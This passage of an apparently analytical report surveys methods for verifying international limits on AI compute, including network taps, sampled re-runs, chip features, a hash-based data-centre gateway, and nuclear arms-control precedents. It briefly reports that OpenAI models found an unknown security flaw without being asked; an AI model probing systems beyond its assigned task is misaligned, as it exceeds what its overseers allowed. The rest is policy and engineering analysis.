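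**Network taps.** The taps are close to existing technology, and Amodo already has a pilot under way. Interpreting the data is harder. A verifier has to establish from the traffic between chips that a cluster ran the declared job and nothing else, and Baker and colleagues consider this problem unsolved. The strongest versions of the method would also need redesigned hardware next to the chips. Harack and colleagues, who favour taps, say the difficulty, cost and time of installing them at scale are still unknown.

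**Re-running samples.** Here the prover records its work as it goes, for instance by saving copies of a model at intervals during training together with the order of the training data. The verifier picks some stretches at random, runs them again and compares the results. If a fraction *f* of the stretches is false and the verifier re-runs *n* of them, the chance of hitting at least one false stretch is

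1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of the records are false, re-running 60 chosen at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are. Sampling is attractive because re-running everything would take as much computing as the original work.

The formula holds only if every false stretch fails the test. Baker and colleagues warn that a prover could design code and data to pass, and they list detecting such tricks as another open problem. If only one false stretch in ten failed, the same 60 re-runs would expose the cheat just 26 per cent of the time. The verifier also needs somewhere to run the samples without learning the prover's secrets, probably a small cluster that both sides trust. Sampling cannot reveal a job that the prover left out of the records.

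**Features inside the chips.** Some useful chip features are already on the market. NVIDIA's H100 has secret keys built in at the factory and can provide evidence of what software it is running, which NVIDIA sells as part of confidential computing. Ansari's main reservation is that the version he reviewed protects work on only one chip at a time, while a frontier training run uses hundreds or thousands. Similar features on ordinary processors have a poor security record, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to break into Intel's.

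Counting a chip's operations would be more useful for enforcing a limit on training. One design scatters 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with under 40,000 transistors. Together they would use about half a per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors, so space is no obstacle, but no working prototype exists. Today's chips have performance counters, but engineers built them for debugging, and the owner can access them through the firmware.

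Adding new features to chips also requires help from companies such as NVIDIA and Huawei, and the other side would have to believe that nothing else had been added. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. One government or philanthropist can therefore do much less with chip features than with taps, which engineers can build using older and simpler chip technology.

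Cruder methods can make up for some of these gaps. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would halt dangerous AI development while keeping today's safe applications. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) adopt its plan to gather all AI chips in buildings monitored by inspectors, cameras and sensors. Where doubts remain, the operator switches the chips off. Because that option is always available, they judge the plan technically sufficient today for known sites. They expect governments would be more willing to sign if better tools allowed permitted work to continue. The Institute for Progress also warns that without better tools, "pacing" AI development could become a euphemism for pausing it.

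None of this helps with a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Using public sources and concentrating on large sites, the research group Epoch AI has located buildings that hold 15 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better, but smaller sites leave fewer traces for them to find, too.

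### How long a usable system would take

Published estimates of when the monitoring technology could be ready range from "now" to about eight years away. One of the shorter estimates comes from Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI. In Plan A, the United States and China trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips and move them to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors may visit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. The AI Futures Project's own announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the plan a recommendation and not a prediction.

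| Source | What would be available | Time | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Inspectors, cameras and shutdowns at known sites | Now | Politics and costs to industry set aside |
| Harack and colleagues | Devices outside the chips | Perhaps several months | A focused effort, with no advanced chips to design |
| Astral Codex Ten on Plan A | Monitoring of licensed data centres | 1–2 years | Both governments control their chips and admit auditors |
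| Harack and colleagues | Verified rules for work in data centres | A few years | Serious effort and political will |
| Ansari, from an earlier study | Chips that count their own operations | 5.5–8 years | Leading chip firms do the work, then new chips spread |

Much of the spread comes from what each source counts as usable. An inspector who can order a shutdown needs no new technology, but a lot is needed for a system that lets a company keep serving millions of customers while proving that it isn't also training a forbidden model.

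Methods also differ in whether they need new chips. Ansari's figure is made up of 18 months to four years for development, then four years for the new chips to become common enough. Devices that can be added to existing data centres avoid most of that wait. In the waiting-time model from the previous section, with both rates of willingness at 0.2 and one year for acceptance, having a tool ready in two years instead of eight makes the expected date of adoption about 3.7 years earlier. A funder in a hurry therefore has a strong reason to start with taps and sensors.

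The sources also assume different opponents. Harack and colleagues deliberately choose a hard case, in which a cheat could spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, better algorithms will get more out of the same chips, and even military and intelligence computing may need checking. They still expect that five years of serious effort would make rules for data centres verifiable, which they are not today. With the same effort, they expect verifiability to reach only "maybe" for warning systems for AI emergencies, and to rise only from "very limited" to "limited" for rules on AI weapons. In their summary, Baker and colleagues tie confidence to progress on a list of research problems and give no date.

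All the estimates for new technology count from the start of a serious effort. Harack and colleagues published their estimate of a few years in July 2025, but the field has only about 50 people, which is hardly a serious effort, so most of that time probably still lies ahead. Waiting for a crisis to prompt the effort would be risky. Cankaya and *The Scramble* both expect that leaders in an emergency will have to work with whatever already exists, and *The Scramble* cites the Cuban missile crisis as a precedent.

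Tracking chips is practical today because very few companies can make them, but that may not last. Ansari thinks it will stay practical for about as long as it takes to develop the missing mechanisms. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) reports that the plan assumes untrackable computing will become feasible in ten years. If so, a method that takes eight years to develop would have only about two years of full use.

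### Reasons to pay without a treaty

Like the fusion reactor in Barrett's account of climate research, several parts of AI verification have a use even if no treaty follows.

Security is the most developed part of this technology. Chip makers already include features that stop tampered software from starting, because their customers worry about hackers and thieves. An AI company that has spent billions on a model wants to stop others from copying it, regardless of relations between the United States and China. The sealed enclosures and vetted firmware that protect the model could also protect a verifier's equipment.

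Customer demand for confidentiality funds related work. A hospital that rents AI chips may want proof that the cloud company cannot read its records, and confidential computing is meant to provide it. Customers may also want to know whether they are getting the model they paid for or a cheaper one. Cankaya cites this as a purely commercial use of verification, and it requires much the same methods as checking a declared job under a treaty.

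US export controls restrict where advanced chips may go, but a chip can be moved after the sale, so the US government has its own reason to develop a way to check where chips are. One method is to have servers at known locations send a chip coded messages and time its replies. A signal cannot travel faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. A chip in Shenzhen that is supposed to be in Frankfurt would take at least 60 milliseconds to reply to a server in Frankfurt. Ansari cites an estimate that setting up and running such a system, with several dozen servers, would cost under $1 million over several years. A government could afford to try this even with no prospect of a treaty.

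Baker and colleagues also see a commercial gain here. If American officials could check how a buyer uses exported chips, they might allow sales to countries they now shut out entirely. But a device that began as a way to enforce American export rules is likely to make the Chinese government suspicious.

Domestic rules also create demand for verification technology. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but regulators depend on the companies' own figures. Ansari found no independent technical check on such figures in the EU, the United States or Britain. A regulator could require one by law, and the EU would not need China's consent to install a compute meter in a Frankfurt data centre. Using it there would show what such equipment costs and how often it fails.

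These other uses cover only part of the work, because they involve weaker opponents. A cloud customer needs protection from a curious employee or a criminal. Under a treaty, the party with the motive to cheat owns the building and has engineers, laboratories and years to take the device apart. Ansari thinks tampering need not be impossible, as long as it leaves traces an inspector would find, which is the approach nuclear inspectors take. Even that is a higher standard than most customers would pay for. Private demand can produce the components and some practical experience, but hardening them against a state will probably need public or philanthropic money.

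Private demand could also shorten the four-year wait for new chips, the longest in the table. If NVIDIA builds better security features into its chips for commercial reasons, those chips spread through data centres before any negotiation, and a later agreement could use them. This works only where those chips are in use, which excludes Chinese data centres that run on Huawei chips.

### Whether AI could speed up the research

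AI systems already do much of the work in AI laboratories. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its models were writing most of the code for its own products and research. The Institute for Progress describes a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 per cent, while two human researchers with similar time improved it by 23 per cent. That project had a clear measure of success, as do several problems in verification. The institute chose recognising workloads and speeding up cryptographic proofs as prize topics because they are easy to specify, which should also make them suitable for automation.

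AI could also help with hostile testing, the step that has seemed to need a state's help. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models found a previously unknown security flaw without anyone asking them to. Models with that ability could continuously search a tap's software for weaknesses. This could bring a private laboratory closer to readiness by itself, though someone would still have to attack the casing with drills and X-rays.

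Physical work limits how much time AI can save. If AI cut the development of an operation-counting chip from four years to six months, making the chips and replacing the old ones would still take four years, so the total would fall from eight years to four and a half. Taps and sensors would benefit more, since a larger share of their remaining problems is in software and analysis.

The prover's engineers would have the same help defeating the equipment. The Institute for Progress estimates that AI's hacking abilities double about every five months. At that rate they grow more than fivefold in a year, so a device that passed its tests would need retesting well before a year was up.

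Automation may also change the deadline for these tools. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028, and the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" want the tools for that situation. If work began at the end of 2026, a two-year project on taps and sensors would finish at the end of 2028, but operation-counting chips would not be common until the middle of 2032 at the earliest, unless AI shortened their development.

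## Designing verification equipment that rivals need not trust

Suppose the British government has a working network tap and the Chinese government is willing to consider it. The British will fear that a tap built by the Chinese operator reports whatever the operator wants, and the Chinese will fear that a tap built by the British sends Britain the data it is supposed to check. Either side can reassure itself by building the tap, but the other side then bears all the risk.

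Nuclear arms controllers have worked on this problem since the late 1980s, when American researchers began building equipment to confirm that a container holds a real warhead. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, describes when each side has to check such equipment. The prover certifies it before agreeing to use it. The verifier authenticates it at the start of every inspection, because the instrument usually stays with the prover between inspections and the prover could tamper with it.

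The usual solution is an information barrier, which is equipment that measures a secret object, such as a warhead, and shows only yes or no, for example with a green or red light. A detector records the warhead's radiation, from which an expert could learn a good deal about its design. A computer inside the equipment then compares the reading with a list of agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, or with a template, a reading from a warhead that both sides already accept as genuine.

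The barrier protects the secret, but the verifier sees only a light and must trust that it reflects the actual measurement. Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) includes a warning that a country which owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can design "a machine that always gives you a green light". Taking the machine apart afterwards might show whether it was rigged, but the prover has good reason to refuse because the machine has just measured a secret weapon.

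Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, reviewed three decades of prototypes and found none that satisfied both sides at once. Most of the designers wanted simple equipment and few achieved it. One American system, meant for a joint project with Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency, used five computers, and its successor ran Windows XP. (A later British and Norwegian project used a much simpler processor.)

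### Why inspections are dangerous for the inspected

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that a common explanation for arms races, the fear of secret cheating, is incomplete, because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. Coe and Vaynman think states refuse because the inspectors would also learn other things, such as how to attack the base they were visiting. Monitoring must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

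Their model gives the first requirement as an inequality. Here it is with invented numbers, ignoring the discount on future benefits. Secret rearmament costs a state 1, succeeds one time in ten, and is worth 50 if it succeeds, so the expected gain is 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4. The agreement offers the state a reward of 10, which it loses if the weapons appear or if monitors discover the programme first. If monitors discover an unfinished programme with probability *τ*, the expected loss is

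(0.1 + 0.9*τ*) × 10

The loss matches the gain when *τ* is one third, so monitoring has to catch at least a third of such programmes. Suppose that inspections able to catch more than a quarter would reveal too many military secrets. Then no level of inspection suits both sides. If engineers find a way to monitor that reveals less, the safe limit might rise from a quarter to a half, and an agreement would become possible even though neither side trusts the other any more than before.

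Research on such equipment could raise willingness as well as readiness. In the adoption game, it lowers *c*, the cost of consenting. In the waiting-time model, it makes *b*, the yearly rate of willingness once the tool is ready, higher than *a*. Coe and Vaynman show that, in their model, a deal would always be possible if monitoring revealed only whether each side was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. This result assumes that both sides would gain by avoiding the cost of an arms race. Daley, who applies their argument to AI, warns that verification can't create this shared interest where none exists.

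Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three sets of cases. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, so an inspection of that office could have helped his enemies find him. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the dockyards, but never agreed on limits for armies and air forces. Britain opposed the inspections that such limits would have needed, partly because inspections would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

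The Cold War provides the best example of equipment design helping rivals reach an agreement. In talks on medium-range missiles from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it couldn't accept such inspections itself. When talks resumed in 1985, the United States asked for access to only one missile factory and devised a sensor for the exit. The sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. The two governments signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987.

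The sensor was only partly responsible. Soviet leaders had also concluded, for reasons unrelated to engineering, that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Arguments over verification continued until the end of the talks and delayed the treaty after negotiators had settled its other terms.

An AI data centre is more like the missile factory than the battleship, since permitted and forbidden work can run on the same chips. According to Daley, a monitor checking a training run might learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and which buildings do national security work. An AI equivalent of the factory sensor would have to show whether the country is complying with the treaty without revealing any of this.

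### A gateway without a shared chip

A chip that both sides trusted would solve much of the problem, but *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a broader working draft by Cankaya, advises researchers to put very little effort into building one. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip without adding a component or changing its layout, and this sabotage is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed avoids this problem by having each side rely only on its own processors. Simple pieces of glass let each side watch what the other's processors send out.

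The gateway sits on the cables between a data centre and the outside world, just inside the point where the operator removes the encryption that protects internet traffic. Every incoming question and outgoing answer passes through it.

A processor in the gateway turns each batch of traffic into a hash, a 256-bit string that serves as a fingerprint. The same data always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. The prover keeps the data and sends only the hashes to the verifier. This commits the prover to its records, because if it later replaced a forbidden answer with a harmless one, the new hash would not match the one the verifier already had.

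A verifier could identify a short message by hashing every likely message in advance and looking for a match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could identify any plausible run of fewer than seven tokens (words or parts of words) within a month. They recommend sending at least ten tokens at a time, or hashing about a hundred packets together.

The verifier relies on the processor that computes the hashes, but that processor also handles the prover's unencrypted data, so the prover has to be sure that only hashes leave it. An optical splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, divides a beam of light so that two receivers get the same signal. It contains no electronics that anyone could reprogram. With a splitter on the processor's outgoing line, the prover gets a copy of every hash and compares it with the hash it computes from its own records.

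A dishonest processor could still hide a message in the timing of its light pulses. The prover therefore passes the hashes through a device of its own, which resends them with clean timing. This device might alter the hashes, so another splitter placed after it lets the verifier's processor check that they are unchanged.

**Shared random numbers.** Each packet of internet traffic has a header with details such as its destination. Some header fields can hold almost any number, so an operator could use them to smuggle out information. The gateway therefore overwrites these fields. The new numbers have to be unpredictable, or outsiders could hijack the connections, but a party that chose them alone could hide messages in them.

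The two sides choose the gateway's random numbers together. Each side's device picks a number and commits to it before seeing the other's. Then both reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ. If the prover picked 0110 and the verifier picked 1100, the gateway uses 1010. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose at random. The devices prepare these numbers in bulk beforehand so that packets don't have to wait. Both sides can check through splitters that the gateway used the right numbers.

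Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and asks the prover to account for them. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets of one token each, and the cluster gave one answer of 120 tokens followed by another of 70. The first hash then covers the whole of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The prover looks this up and supplies the two questions and their answers to a closed facility, which runs the model again and hashes the output. If the new hash matches the old one, the cluster's output was what the prover says it was.

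If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the chance of catching a false one in *k* checks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, the formula given earlier for re-running stretches of training. With 3,200 checks, a verifier has a 96 per cent chance of catching a prover who misreports 0.1 per cent of its records. In a cluster of 100,000 chips that share the work equally, that would be the output of about 100 chips.

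A prover might need to falsify far fewer records than that to get one valuable result out of the building. If only one record in 100,000 is false, the same 3,200 checks will find a false record about 3 per cent of the time. But the verifier also has other evidence, because a cluster that did all its declared work would have little time left for a large secret job.

The closed facility raises the problem of trust again, because running a large model quickly takes advanced AI chips that neither side can fully inspect. In Cankaya's draft, each side supervises these chips with its own small, simple computer. The computer gives a fast chip the question but not the answer the prover claims to have given, so a sabotaged chip can't fake a match by copying it. The two sides' computers then compare verdicts, and nothing leaves the facility unless they agree. A sabotaged device could still send a tiny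 signal by causing a false disagreement, so the parties would limit how many faults they tolerate before investigating.

### What the gateway costs and what it leaves open

Cankaya and colleagues expect the parts for a demonstration device to cost less than the few months of engineers' time needed to build it. A reprogrammable chip costing about $4,000 could use an eighth of its capacity to hash roughly 410 gigabits per second, about four times the traffic on a typical link. Storage costs more. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, they calculate that a year of the prover's records would fill at most 1,260 petabytes, or about €22.5 million worth of hard drives. That is less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre, and more efficient record-keeping could reduce the storage cost by several orders of magnitude. These figures leave out the guards, the closed facility and the specialists who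 would have to attack the system, which might well cost more than the equipment.

The largest technical gap is that AI models don't always give exactly the same output when someone runs them again, because tiny rounding differences add up. A verifier who tolerates small mismatches leaves room for someone to hide data in the outputs. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case, with 200,000 chips working at full capacity, about 40 megabits per second could escape this way, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. The gateway is much less useful until someone closes this gap. Several teams have made progress by showing that models can give identical results when the hardware and settings stay the same, apparently with little loss of speed.

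The design also assumes that the gateway is the only way out of the building. Guards and sensors would have to ensure this, and Cankaya and colleagues leave that work to others. The gateway does not limit hidden messages coming in.

False alarms are a further difficulty. A hash might fail to match because the prover cheated, because a disk failed or because the checking software had a bug. If the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but if the prover can blame every mismatch on a fault, the checks won't deter cheating. Cankaya's draft calls for tests to measure how often innocent errors occur, and for an agreed procedure that reveals more data step by step until the cause is clear. The draft doesn't yet specify the procedure.

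### Comparing warheads without recording the secret

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to check a warhead without measuring anything secret, so that no computer would have to hide secret data. They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, where one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

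They explain it with marbles. Alice has two small bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. Within each pair, both buckets hold the same large number of marbles, which she has chosen at random. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then pours one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts again. If the bags held 37 marbles each and the buckets 5,412, he finds 5,449 in both. He knows that the bags were equal but can't tell how many marbles came from them. If Alice rigs one pair, there is only a one-in-ten chance that Bob leaves it until last.

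With warheads, neutrons replace the marbles. A beam of neutrons passes through the object, and detectors on the far side record how many get through at each point, producing something like an X-ray image. That image is secret, so the prover loads the detectors beforehand with its negative. Suppose an empty beam would give 1,200 counts at one point and a genuine warhead lets through 700. The prover loads that detector with 500. A genuine warhead then brings the total to 1,200 there and at every other point, and the verifier sees a flat, uninformative picture. If the prover had removed some plutonium and 850 neutrons got through, the total would be 1,350. Random variation at that level is only about 35 counts, so the extra 150 would stand out.

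The prover could try to load a negative that matches a fake warhead. To prevent this, the inspector randomly assigns one set of loaded detectors to the test object and the other to a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. If the negative made for the fake ends up behind the real warhead, the picture is wrong. A prover who cheats has a one-in-two chance of passing each round, and about a 3 per cent chance of passing five in a row. This is consistent with a set of slides by Glaser (2015), which gives 95 per cent confidence after five rounds.

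In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the method on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes. Their detectors contained no electronics. Neutrons left bubbles in a gel-like material, and the experimenters counted the bubbles from photographs. When the test object matched the reference, the counts were flat apart from random variation. Of four altered patterns, the detectors clearly exposed the three in which the experimenters had swapped the two sides, added a steel cube or removed one. The fourth, in which aluminium replaced one steel cube, was harder to tell apart from the reference. A matching object would produce a result that unusual about 1.3 per cent of the time, and Philippe and colleagues suggest repeating the test for differences that small.

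In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues describe a review of the proposal by a panel at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The panel's main concern was the reference warhead. The method shows only that objects are alike, so a row of identical empty containers would pass. The parties therefore need one warhead they know is real, perhaps taken from a deployed missile, which they must guard between inspections and bring to each one. Marleau and colleagues also point out that a failed test reveals part of the negative, and so part of the secret. Even slight misalignments could leak a little each time. Cryptographers make such proofs reliable by repeating them many times, but a single warhead measurement could take hours.

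The panel liked having the inspector choose at the last minute and thought this could be useful with other kinds of detector. The gateway uses the same idea, since the prover has to commit to its records before it knows which ones the verifier will check.

### A computer simple enough to inspect

Kütt and Glaser kept the information barrier and replaced the computer behind it. Their prototype runs on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s whose 6502 processor dates from the 1970s. The processor has 4,237 transistors, while an NVIDIA H100 has about 19 million times as many. Kütt told Princeton Engineering that scientists "can literally check every transistor in the circuit".

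The processor's age, like its simplicity, makes it easier to trust. Its designers in the 1970s were making a chip for home computers and could not have known that arms inspectors might use it half a century later, so they are unlikely to have planted a trapdoor for that purpose. The processor is also too weak to run much hidden software alongside its real task. The whole program takes up about 4,000 bytes, and Kütt and Glaser have published it with the circuit designs.

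The prototype counts about 262,000 gamma rays, which would take two to three minutes in a realistic inspection, and sorts them into twelve energy ranges. It then compares the count in each range, *M*, with the template's count, *T*, and adds up

(*M* − *T*)² / *T*

over the twelve ranges. If one range has 10,000 counts in the template and 10,300 in the test, it contributes 9. A total above an agreed limit means that the object fails. Kütt and Glaser measured a matching radioactive source 150 times and a slightly different one 150 times, and the totals fell into two clearly separate groups.

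Nobody has used the prototype on a warhead. A verifier would also need to confirm that its processor is a real 6502 and not a modern imitation, which Kütt and Glaser suggest doing with high-resolution X-rays. As with other equipment of this type, the template has to stay secret between inspections.

Old processors are too slow for most data-centre work. The 6502 handles eight bits at a time and runs at about a million steps per second. Even if it could read one byte per step, which is faster than it can really go, it would need more than three hours to read one second of traffic from a 100-gigabit link. But designers can still keep the trusted part small. Like the Apple, the simple computers that supervise the fast chips in Cankaya's closed facility make the final comparison on hardware that its owner can understand.

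### How much of the acceptance period design can save

| Design | Why the verifier can believe the result | Why the prover's secret is safe | What the prover still has to allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre gateway | Its own processor makes the hashes, and it picks the spot checks | Only hashes leave, and the prover sees each one | Guards, cable inspections and a facility for re-running work |
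| Zero-knowledge warhead comparison | It chooses at random which detectors to use | The detectors never hold the secret image | Joint custody of a genuine reference warhead |
| Old electronics | It can inspect the whole processor | The screen or light shows only pass or fail | Inspection of the equipment and a trusted template |

These designs save time mainly by removing a task that might never end. With an ordinary information barrier or a shared chip, each side must confirm that millions or billions of transistors contain nothing hidden, and Cankaya's draft quotes a review that found no accepted way to do that. A laboratory can finish checking a glass splitter or a processor with 4,237 transistors.

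Nobody has measured how much time simpler equipment would save. In the earlier example with a two-year acceptance period, a political opening had a 45 per cent chance of lasting long enough. If simpler equipment cut inspection and testing from a year to six months, the chance would rise to 55 per cent. Cankaya's draft sets a more ambitious goal of installing equipment in weeks or months, using parts already on the market, at less than a tenth and ideally a hundredth of the cost of the data centre being monitored.

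The nuclear record is little help in judging such hopes, because governments have never had to decide whether to rely on a device that authenticates individual warheads. Past treaties limited missiles and bombers instead, which are easier to count. The American Physical Society's *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* reports little progress on the zero-knowledge method since 2014 and little need for any. Goldston described the situation as "Wait and Hurry Up", reversing the army saying "hurry up and wait". No device has been accepted in thirty years, perhaps because the designs were not good enough or because nobody needed one badly enough to finish developing it.

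Good design also can't determine what a rival might learn by combining the equipment's output with other information. Daley notes that even a bare series of compliance reports could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially alongside satellite pictures and power readings, and that better AI could extract more from stored data years later. He wants designers to measure how much their equipment leaks under repeated queries, and to let the prover check what the verifier collected and kept. Even with these measures, a prover may refuse a device that is safe today because it fears future analysis of the data.

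Above all, the gateway needs people on site. Cankaya's draft assumes sensors for stray radio signals and continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, everyone who enters, and the cables to the taps. Both sides would also inspect the splitters and other optical parts at random, and could send any of them to a laboratory with almost no notice. The prover would have to allow all this for as long as the agreement lasted.

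## What open publication of verification methods does

Some of this checking can begin before either government agrees to anything. Cankaya and colleagues have published their gateway design, so engineers in Beijing can look for flaws in it now, without anyone's permission. When a political opening comes, they will have less checking left to do.

### Four effects on the acceptance period

Most simply, publication lets rivals inspect the method. They can read how the equipment works, object to parts of it and ask for changes, which would otherwise take up the first months of the acceptance period. Until the equipment arrives at the data centre, they can't check that it matches the published design.

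Rivals can also reproduce the method if the publication includes code, a parts list and test data. Building a copy in advance shortens the testing. A government will probably trust its own results more than foreign ones, and it can attack its own copy with techniques it would never use in front of the other side's engineers.

A government's inspection teams need people who have built and attacked a copy of a published verification system. A country that starts training them only when talks begin may be short of inspectors for years. Having its own experts early can speed up both testing and installation.

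Publication also lets each side know that the other knows the method. If a spy stole an unpublished design, engineers at home could study and copy it, but their diplomats could hardly admit to having read it. When the design is public, negotiators can start by discussing how many taps to install and where, instead of whether taps could work. This saves time mainly in the talks, before the acceptance period begins.

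Something similar happened in the test ban talks of late 1962, after three American and three Soviet scientists at a conference in London suggested using sealed automatic seismographs, nicknamed "black boxes". The Soviet government soon proposed using them, and *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) recounts that the two governments were soon exchanging data on background noise at possible sites. Because both sides already knew the idea, they moved quickly to the details, but then got stuck. The Americans thought seven boxes might be enough, but by the end of January 1963 the Soviets would accept only three.

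In the earlier example, acceptance took two years, one of them for inspection and testing. Suppose the rival spends nine months of that year studying the design, building a copy and training staff, and three months checking the delivered equipment. If it does the nine months' work in advance, acceptance takes fifteen months, and the chance that an opening lasts long enough rises from 45 to 61 per cent. But the rival has to choose to do this work when it may see no prospect of an agreement.

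### The seismograph network

Before 1960, governments had little shared data to argue from. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* reports that Soviet and American scientists disagreed along national lines about instruments, theories and data handling. When the Americans presented new measurements from Nevada in 1959, the Soviets refused to consider them because the seismometers were not the type that experts from both sides had specified.

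The Americans were just as dismissive a year later. In March 1960 Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia and reported seismic waves as strong as those from a five-kiloton nuclear test in Nevada. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, rejected the claim because the Soviets had "not given any confirmatory details". Richards and Zavales think the Soviets were probably right, since seismologists would now expect about the same magnitude from both explosions.

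The World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network, which Project Vela paid for, removed one source of such disputes. In March 1959, a panel advising President Eisenhower had recommended installing modern instruments at 100 to 200 existing stations around the world. The first standard station began operating in 1961, and the network grew to about 125 stations, most of them outside the United States. According to *The Albuquerque Seismological Lab WWSSN film chip preservation project*, every station had the same six sensors, and the records for 1962 to 1978 fill about 3.7 million pieces of film, each covering one day.

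*Global seismographic networks part I* (Tripathy-Lang and Bohon) describes these well-calibrated recordings as easily available. A seismologist could therefore compare stations on two continents without first working out how their instruments differed. *World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network* (Peterson and Hutt, 2014) also provides the formulas for converting a line on a paper recording back into ground movement. The programme trained people as well. According to DARPA's *Vela*, the agency ran workshops and funded research projects in other countries.

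Better data soon made experts more confident in monitoring. In 1959 the Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists put the number at about zero. Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the US government had wanted in 1963.

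Measurements from more places also exposed an error in the formula used to convert earthquake magnitude, *m*, into explosive yield, *Y*, in kilotons. In early 1960 both governments were prepared to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, though they disagreed about inspections and smaller tests. The yield such a ban would have allowed depends on the formula.

| Formula (logarithms to base 10) | Where it applies | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
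|---|---|---|
| *m* = 3.9 + 0.67 log *Y* | Nevada, as understood around 1960 | About 19 kilotons |
| *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y* | Nevada, as published in 1981 | About 10 kilotons |
| *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y* | The main Soviet site, as published in 1992 | About 2.5 kilotons |

The ban would have let the United States test devices in Nevada about four times as powerful as those the Soviet Union could have tested at the site it later developed in Kazakhstan. The first formula came from a handful of explosions in one kind of rock, and more careful work in Nevada would not have revealed how different Kazakhstan was. Similarly, a method for recognising AI training from power readings might work on NVIDIA chips and fail on Huawei's. Chinese engineers who have the published method are best placed to find out whether it does.

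Old seismic recordings can stay useful for decades. A public archive described in IRIS's *WWSSN Film Chips* holds scans of over 30,000 films of 78 earthquakes and 156 nuclear events, so anyone can test a new method of telling the two apart. An AI equivalent would be a public library of power and network readings from known computing jobs, including training runs that someone had tried to disguise. Researchers could use it to measure the false-alarm rates that Ansari could not find in any published study.

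It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from openness. American seismology received about $0.7 million a year before 1960, and the panel's plan for better instruments and research cost about $18 million a year. That much money would have improved monitoring even if the data had stayed secret. The Soviet Union declined to host a station, and the United States presented the network to host countries as basic science without disclosing its full surveillance purpose. A comprehensive test ban treaty did not open for signature until 1996, almost thirty years after monitoring reached the standard of 1963.

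### Sharing the locks on nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s, the US government also gave its main rival, the Soviet Union, technical knowledge directly. It shared the basic designs of permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports this, drawing on *Keep your enemies safer*, a 2024 article by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding.

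They say this was possible because both governments could see that they would benefit if nobody set off a weapon by accident or without orders, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. Knowing how a combination lock works also doesn't tell anyone the combination.

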